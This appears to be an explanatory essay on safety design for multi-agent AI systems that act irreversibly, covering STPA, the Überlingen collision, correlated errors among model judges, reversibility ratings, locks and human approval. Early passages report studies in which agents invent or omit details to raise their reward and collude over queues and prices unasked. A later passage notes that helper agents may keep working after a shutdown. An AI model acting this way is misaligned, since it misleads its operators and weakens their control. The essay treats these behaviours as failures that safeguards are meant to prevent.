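Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of agents in 15 kinds of simulated work and found several behaviors that could contribute to such a cascade. The risks they list include messages changing meaning as they pass from agent to agent, and agents leaving out or inventing details when this improves their own reward. When instructions were ambiguous or conditions had changed, agents with fixed roles tended to carry on with their own tasks without stopping to ask.

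The agents did worst when their instructions were moderately unclear, because their attempts to adapt clashed with the roles they had been given. They could follow clear instructions, and when instructions were very vague they worked out how to divide the work themselves. This is worrying because people often give instructions that are clear about the main task and vague about the exceptions.

### Reviewers who share a blind spot

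A company might try to prevent such losses by having several agents review each deletion. As with the controllers who voted on a risky action, this helps less when the agents make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a dangerous command 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 times. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they share, as might happen with copies of one model, all three miss it about 5 per cent of the time, which is fifty times as often.

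Discussion can create the same problem among reviewers who begin with different views. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, groups that deliberated over several rounds drifted towards the majority's opinion, even when the moderator had initially opposed it and a minority had expert knowledge. When one agent had a sign of authority, those after it dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted its position. A unanimous vote after such a discussion may represent one agent's judgement. This is the common-cause error again, except that the agents pass it to each other instead of getting it from the same faulty gauge.

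Agents also cooperated in ways nobody had asked for. Where several competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time, two could move each other forward in the queue while the others waited. Simulated sellers gradually began keeping prices high without any explicit agreement. Often, telling the agents to behave fairly did not stop this cooperation as long as they still benefited from it. Prompting agents to show restraint in a crisis may fail for the same reason if they can win by escalating.

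Huang and colleagues repeated each condition and changed one feature of the group at a time, so their results are better evidence of cause and effect than anecdotes would be. But they measured harms such as high prices, unfair queues and poor group decisions, most of which can be corrected. Their results do not show how often interacting agents would permanently destroy something, or whether agents become more careful when they know that an action is final.

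Real accidents could help to answer this if investigators separate failures of interaction from failures of a single agent. If one coding agent misreads an instruction and wipes a database, the loss may be total, but it would have happened without any other agent present. Investigators can ask whether the loss would still have occurred if each agent had worked alone with accurate information. To answer that, they need a record of what every agent saw, what it was told and when it acted. The flash crash of 2010 is informative because the exchange had such a record for every trade. The false report about the Chinese ship is harder to classify because a human analyst carried the error from one use of AI to the next.

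## Designing AI systems in which several agents can act irreversibly

Designers can look for failures of interaction before they switch anything on, but testing the agents one at a time won't reveal them.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) for such cases. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part has broken. Each controller acts on its own model of the process it controls, and accidents often begin when that model is out of date or differs from another controller's.

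Trouble is most likely in *overlap areas*, where two controllers act on the same thing, and *boundary areas*, where two processes meet and nobody is clearly responsible for the connection. One study of the steel industry found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened in overlap areas, although these areas made up only a small share of the total. In a boundary area at one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it.

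In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing 26 people. An officer on the radar plane thought she was responsible only for aircraft south of a line. The colleague responsible for the area north of it thought the first officer was tracking aircraft there too.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was working at two screens about three metres apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone line, and the backup line was programmed incorrectly.

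Both planes carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft. When two planes with TCAS get too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs what happened next.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic nearby |
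| 43 | Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | Zurich repeats its order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the traffic controller is busy at the other screen |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, was to climb. The commander replied that the traffic controller was guiding them down. Both planes descended and collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

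The collision would have been prevented if both crews had obeyed the same source, either the air traffic controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. But the Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, whereas the Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to follow TCAS at once. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) lists contradictory rules among the systemic causes, along with managers' tolerance over several years of one person working alone at night.

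In Leveson's terms, this was an overlap area with no agreed order of priority. The traffic controller also lacked feedback. TCAS gave its advice only to the crews, so the controller repeated an order without knowing that TCAS had just given the opposite one. The BFU recommended that TCAS take priority everywhere and that its advice also be shown to controllers on the ground.

A near miss had already exposed the same conflict. In January 2001 a traffic controller in Tokyo mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend while its TCAS instructed it to climb. The other plane was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The 747 dived under it, seriously injuring nine people on board. Japanese investigators recommended that pilots always follow TCAS, but they published this a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

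### Applying the method to three agents

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes a four-step method in which analysts define the losses and hazards that matter, model who controls what, identify unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using the method on real projects.

Suppose a company that rents out holiday cottages runs three AI agents, which share a database and a payment account. The bookings agent handles cancellations and refunds guests. The accounts agent pays cottage owners and suppliers, and returns any credit left on a guest's account. The records agent deletes personal data that the company no longer needs. A human manager can freeze the payment account.

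The company first lists the losses it wants to avoid: money it cannot recover, records it cannot rebuild, and contracts with owners that it cannot renew. It then diagrams each agent's commands and what the agent learns afterwards. The diagram shows that two agents can send money to the same guest, that refunds appear in the ledger only the next morning, and that nobody tells the records agent about disputes.

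For each command, the company asks when giving it, withholding it, or giving it at the wrong time would cause harm.

| Command | Harmful to give | Harmful to withhold | Harmful at the wrong time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a guest | Another agent has already repaid the guest | The guest needs the money to book elsewhere | The guest's own payment has not cleared |
| Delete a guest's data | It is the only record of a dispute | The company has promised to delete it | A final bill is still outstanding |
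| Freeze the account | An owner's payment is due tonight | A faulty agent keeps paying | Half of a linked pair of payments has gone out |

The last step is to explain how each harm could happen. For example, a guest cancels and the bookings agent refunds £800. The ledger still shows the £800 credit until the next morning, so the accounts agent refunds it again overnight. Harm can also arise when two agents' rules conflict. The records agent deletes bank details 30 days after a stay, but guests have 60 days to dispute a damage charge. If a guest wins on day 50, the company no longer knows where to send the money.

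The company can address both problems without a more capable model. It can let only the accounts agent pay guests, and forbid the deletion of bank details until the dispute period ends.

The method depends on somebody thinking of the right scenario. Analysts examined Überlingen and the helicopter shootdown afterwards, when it was easier to see which gap had mattered. Agents built on language models make this harder because they can improvise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, points out that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do. It recommends testing the assembled group in a closed environment, starting with few agents and few permitted actions. Testers should also introduce faults on purpose, such as late replies and contradictory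 results, to see whether the group contains them or makes them worse.

### How many agents should have to agree

The company may still want several agents to check its largest payments. Suppose three agents examine each request. If the payment is wrong, each agent triggers it anyway 1 per cent of the time. If the payment should go ahead, each agent fails to trigger it 5 per cent of the time. When their errors are independent, the probability that at least k of n agents trigger a wrong payment is

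P = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

where p is 0.01 and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents out of n. The same formula gives the chance that a needed payment fails, with p as 0.05 and k as the number of silent agents that is enough to block it. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of wrong triggers are common-cause errors shared by all three agents.

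| Agents who must agree | Needed payment fails | Wrong payment goes out, independent errors | Wrong payment goes out, a tenth common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.0125% | 2.97% | 2.77% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 14.3% | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

When agents err independently, requiring two of them to approve a payment is far safer than requiring one, and requiring three is safer still. But some faults are shared, such as a badly scanned invoice that would fool any agent that read it. Suppose such faults lead all three agents to approve a wrong payment 0.1 per cent of the time. No voting rule can bring the risk below that. If two approvals are enough, the agents' separate mistakes add only about 0.02 percentage points. Requiring the third approval removes almost all of that addition but makes a needed payment about twenty times as likely to fail.

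The right rule depends on how bad each mistake is and how often it can arise. Suppose that of 1,000 requests, 900 should go ahead and 100 should not. With the common-cause errors, requiring three agents to approve instead of two prevents about 0.024 wrong payments and blocks about 122 more good ones. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong payment is about 5,000 times as bad as a blocked good one. That ratio is unrealistic for plumbers' bills, but it might be reasonable for a payment that could bankrupt the company, as long as somebody can resend a blocked payment the next day.

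Shared failures to act also weaken the rule of one. If a tenth of these failures affect all three agents at once, the chance that nobody makes a needed payment rises from 0.0125 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Backup agents add little protection if they depend on the same database connection.

### Copies of one model as checks

A tenth may well be too optimistic for agents that run on language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli compared them with the majority view of 100 people on each item, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

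effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. At this level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

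If the agents' errors on payments were as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges, and every shared error affected all three agents, a rule of two would let through about 0.4 per cent of wrong payments instead of 0.03 per cent. This estimate is rough because Kohli's judges erred on about a third of the items, many of which people also disagree about, and rare payment errors may be more or less correlated.

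Other measurements support this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Better models may not solve the problem either, because more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

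Copies of one model are more likely to fail together than different models are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the results by majority vote. Three programs from the same model achieved 27 per cent of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have brought, compared with 44 per cent for three programs from a mixture of models. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and programs shared even more failures on unusual inputs, where an independent check would be most useful.

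But the mixed groups were no more reliable overall. They completely solved 90 per cent of problems, compared with 92 per cent for single-model groups, probably because mixing brought in weaker models. A company with one very good model should therefore not replace it with two mediocre ones just for variety.

Voting can still be useful when errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. They used coding agents instead, and 48 of the agents' versions passed an entry test. In a million trials, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.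 Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting the few very bad versions.

A company that wants varied models could measure how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by measuring how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. The pairs that differed most showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their answers predicted very little. The result is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way prevents accidents.

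Giving the second check different evidence is often better than giving it a different model. A simple program can compare the account number on an invoice with the one in the signed contract, and it will not misread a scanned page the way a language model might. NORAD likewise used both satellites and radars, which gave it different kinds of evidence. When agents vote, Reid and colleagues advise hiding the others' answers from each agent until it has given its own, so that the agents do not all follow the first one to answer.

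### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Requiring two agents to agree on every action would be slow and wasteful, so the company needs to know which actions warrant it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools that agents can use on a five-step scale. The lowest step, for tools that only read information, contains 62 per cent of them. The highest step, for tools whose actions nobody can take back, such as deliberately sending information to outsiders, contains 21 per cent. The system also puts any tool it does not recognise on the highest step.

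An action counts as exactly reversible only if somebody saved the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message may meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because its readers still remember it after it is deleted.

When several agents share a system, undoing one agent's action can destroy another's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let somebody else add to it, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to its original state but erased the later addition. A more careful method merged the versions, keeping both when the changes were in different paragraphs and requesting help when they overlapped. In the cottage company, the accounts agent might restore yesterday's ledger to remove one bad entry and also delete forty good ones.

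Rolling back the agent itself can make it repeat an irreversible action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which it can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which it often cannot restore. An agent that returns to its memory of an hour ago has no record of paying an invoice since then, and may pay it again. It needs a permanent list of completed irreversible actions, stored outside its memory, and should check that list before each payment.

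An automatic system can also check whether an action can be reversed before allowing it. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action by the steps available to reverse it. A step that fully reverses the action gets full weight, a partial remedy loses weight in proportion to what it fails to restore, and an action with an irreversible or external effect scores zero.

The ratings are a matter of judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI system, the results matched the draft ratings for only 75 and were higher for most of the others. Many disagreements were about what to count, such as the possibility that someone outside had noticed a change. A company should therefore rate its own tools in its own setting, because deleting a file, for example, is much more serious when there is no recent backup.

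### Single owners and locks

Giving each shared resource one owner is the simplest way to prevent conflicting actions. If only the accounts agent can make payments, the bookings agent has to send it a request, and the accounts agent can see that the guest has already received £800. But if the accounts agent stops, nobody gets paid, and if it misunderstands a rule, the mistake is harder to notice because no other agent makes payments to compare with its own.

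When several agents must change the same data, a *lock* lets one of them work while the others wait. The bookings agent locks a guest's account, reads the balance, pays the refund, records it and releases the lock. The accounts agent then sees the new balance. The bookings agent has to hold the lock for the whole sequence, because if it released the lock between reading and paying, another agent could act on the old balance.

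Locks can also stop work. Suppose the bookings agent has locked a guest's record and needs the payment account, while the accounts agent has locked the payment account and needs the guest's record. Each will wait for the other forever. Programmers call this a *deadlock*, and they usually prevent it by making every agent take locks in the same order.

If locks expire after a few minutes, a crashed agent can't hold one forever, but a slow agent can lose its lock without noticing. The bookings agent might think for ten minutes and then send a payment based on an old balance. To prevent this, the system can give each new lock a higher number than the last, and the payment service can refuse any instruction with a lower number than one it has already received. Databases have used locks for decades, but a language model may hold one much longer than an ordinary program does while it reasons about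 what to do.

### Committing together and repairing afterwards

Some tasks go wrong if they are only half done. For example, when a guest moves to another cottage, the company has to cancel one booking and make another. In a *two-phase commit*, a coordinator first checks whether every part of the system is ready. Each part that is ready saves what it needs and guarantees that it can finish. The coordinator tells the parts to go ahead only if all of them have given this guarantee. Otherwise, it tells them all to cancel.

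Two-phase commit prevents half-finished changes, but it can leave agents stuck. An agent that has promised to commit and then loses contact cannot safely go ahead or cancel, because the others may have done the opposite. The generals who could not confirm an attack by messenger had the same problem. Two-phase commit handles it by making the agent keep its resources locked and wait.

The method also works only if every participant can guarantee its action before carrying it out. A database can do this, and a card company can reserve money on a customer's account before taking it, but publishing an announcement or sending an email has no preparatory stage.

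For such tasks, designers can give each step a *compensating step* that repairs its effects. If the new cottage turns out to be unavailable, the company restores the old booking and refunds the difference. Compensation avoids long locks, but it rarely puts everything back exactly as before; for example, another guest may already have taken the old cottage. Even inside a database, Waghmare and Sufi found that deleting a newly created table could leave a small internal table behind.

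Steps that nobody can repair should wait until all the others have succeeded. For example, if the company confirms the new cottage before it sends the guest money, it has no payment to recover when the confirmation fails.

### Delays and spending limits

A delay makes an irreversible action reversible for a short time. The company places each payment in a queue, where anyone can cancel it before the company sends it. Suppose the time that checks take to find a bad payment follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes. The share still undetected after t minutes is then e^(−t/20), so holding payments for 20 minutes catches 63 per cent of the bad ones, and holding them for an hour catches 95 per cent. A second hour catches only about another 5 per cent.

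These figures assume that something is checking the queue, since otherwise a delay only postpones the loss. Each extra minute also slows every good payment, so the company would probably want a longer wait for large or unusual payments and a faster route for urgent ones. When machines react to one another, even a very short delay may help, as the trading pause of 2010 suggests.

A spending limit caps how much money agents can lose through mistakes, though it does not prevent the mistakes. The company has to specify whether the limit applies to each agent or to the group. If each of three agents can spend £1,000 a day, the group can lose £3,000 a day. Giving them a shared limit of £1,000 brings back the problem of overlapping control, because all three may check the remaining budget at the same moment and each spend all of it. The agents should therefore reserve money before spending it, so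 that what one agent has reserved is no longer available to the others.

Reid and colleagues recommend similar ceilings on the number of agents running at once, the rate at which they call other services and the computing resources they use. These limits work even when nobody has foreseen the fault, a major advantage over rules written for known errors. But they can block legitimate work on an exceptionally busy day, so somebody needs the authority to raise them.

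### Human approval under a heavy load

The usual advice is that agents should ask a human before any irreversible action, because a person who knows the business can notice things that all the agents have missed. This works well for ten requests a day, but a busy group of agents can easily produce a thousand.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks. The rules would have required permission an average of 1.57 times per task, almost exactly as often as a simple rule that required it before every change, so sorting actions carefully did not reduce the work in this test. At that rate, a company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day would generate about 1,570 requests, and one person working eight hours without a break would have about 18 seconds for each.

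Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers become less careful under such a load. They come to trust the system because it is usually right, and repeated decisions tire them until they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills needed to spot an error. None of this is visible from outside, because the log records careless and careful approvals in the same way.

Companies can measure how much reviewers' accuracy drops on busy days by mixing known errors into the queue. Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors on a quiet day and 12 of 20 on a busy one. If there are 1,570 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, about one dangerous request gets through each week at the quiet-day rate and more than four at the busy-day rate. Twenty test cases give only a rough estimate, but that is much better than assuming that every approval is careful.

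Reid and colleagues advise capping each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the cap, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automatic rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people so that reviewers stay in practice. A second approver helps less if each assumes the other has read the request, although the two-person rule for nuclear weapons has the same weakness and is still worthwhile.

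### Easy stopping and its limits

Many safety rules make stopping easier than acting by requiring several agents to agree before an irreversible action but letting any one of them halt it. Like any veto, this is sensible as long as the group can still act later.

Giving each agent a veto can amount to requiring unanimity. If silence counts as a veto, needed payments in the earlier example fail 14.3 per cent of the time, just as they do under the rule of three. The company could instead require two votes in favour and no active objection. If each agent votes for a needed payment 95 per cent of the time, stays silent 4 per cent and wrongly objects 1 per cent, the payment fails only about 3.4 per cent of the time. If an agent that doesn't fall for a wrong payment objects to it half the time, the objections also halve the rate of wrong payments caused by independent errors, to about 0.015 per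 cent.

However, stopping is not always safe. If an owner's contract lapses unless the company pays by midnight, freezing the account at 11 p.m. is also an irreversible action, and the curse of the lone decision-maker applies to it. If any one of three agents can freeze the account by objecting, and each independently objects by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the company loses almost 3 per cent of such contracts.

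Decision-makers may have little time to stop and talk, as the Überlingen collision shows. The planes could not stop in the air, and the crews had 36 seconds between the first instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the impact. The investigators concluded that checking with the ground after such a warning would defeat the system's purpose, because too little time might remain to avoid a collision. The better remedy was to decide in advance which order the pilots should follow.

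Agents that act quickly need a similar rule for stopping each task safely. An agent transferring files can stop after the current file. One making two linked payments should complete or reverse both before it stops. If a contract deadline is close, the agent might pay the minimum needed to keep the contract in force, then wait for a person. Designers have to choose these stopping points beforehand because an agent may misjudge what is safe during a failure.

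A stop must also reach every agent that is still working. Some agents create helpers and give them tasks. If the manager shuts down only the main agent, its helpers may carry on unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every helper, and that helpers have a limited lifespan in case the signal fails to arrive. When work must be stopped carefully, the signal should tell the helpers to go to a safe stopping point instead of cutting them off halfway.

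An agent's objection can also be set to expire. If it lapses after an hour unless the agent renews it with a reason, one confused agent can't block a payment forever. For actions that could destroy the database, the company might prefer an objection that stays in force until a person removes it.

### What current guidance asks for

The guide by Reid and colleagues, published in August 2026, asks companies to keep human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or unusual, and for cases where the system has little confidence. Besides approving actions, reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect. Each agent should have its own identity and a named person accountable for it. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task requires, and the system should check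 those permissions again at each sensitive step.

The guide also recommends recording the full sequence of actions, messages and intermediate results. The guide is advisory, but AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires these records. One of the guide's simplest suggestions is to ask whether a job needs an autonomous agent at all. Many jobs can follow a fixed sequence of steps, and Reid and colleagues point to common patterns for these that Anthropic has published.

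Technical standards help companies sort actions, but not enough. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Under the protocol, users should not trust these labels unless they trust whoever supplied them. The labels also don't show who could undo an action or for how long. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own scale, the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. Their software asks for permission by default unless an action is read-only or exactly reversible.

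Most of these safeguards assume that one organisation controls all the agents. The cottage company can lock its own database and shut down its own agents, but not those of a bank or a cleaning firm. Reid and colleagues call a system *federated* when several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and *open* when no common authority exists. In a federated system, the partners can agree in advance who has priority, who may stop what, and how they will reach one another when something goes wrong. On the open internet, a company may be able to do little more than restrict its own agents.

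Agreements between organisations also have to cover broken communications. A traffic controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger over Überlingen on radar and tried three times to telephone Zurich, but the line was dead. The controller could technically have broadcast a general warning on the emergency radio frequency, but the rules required controllers to coordinate with the responsible centre before acting outside their own area, and Karlsruhe had no way to reach it.
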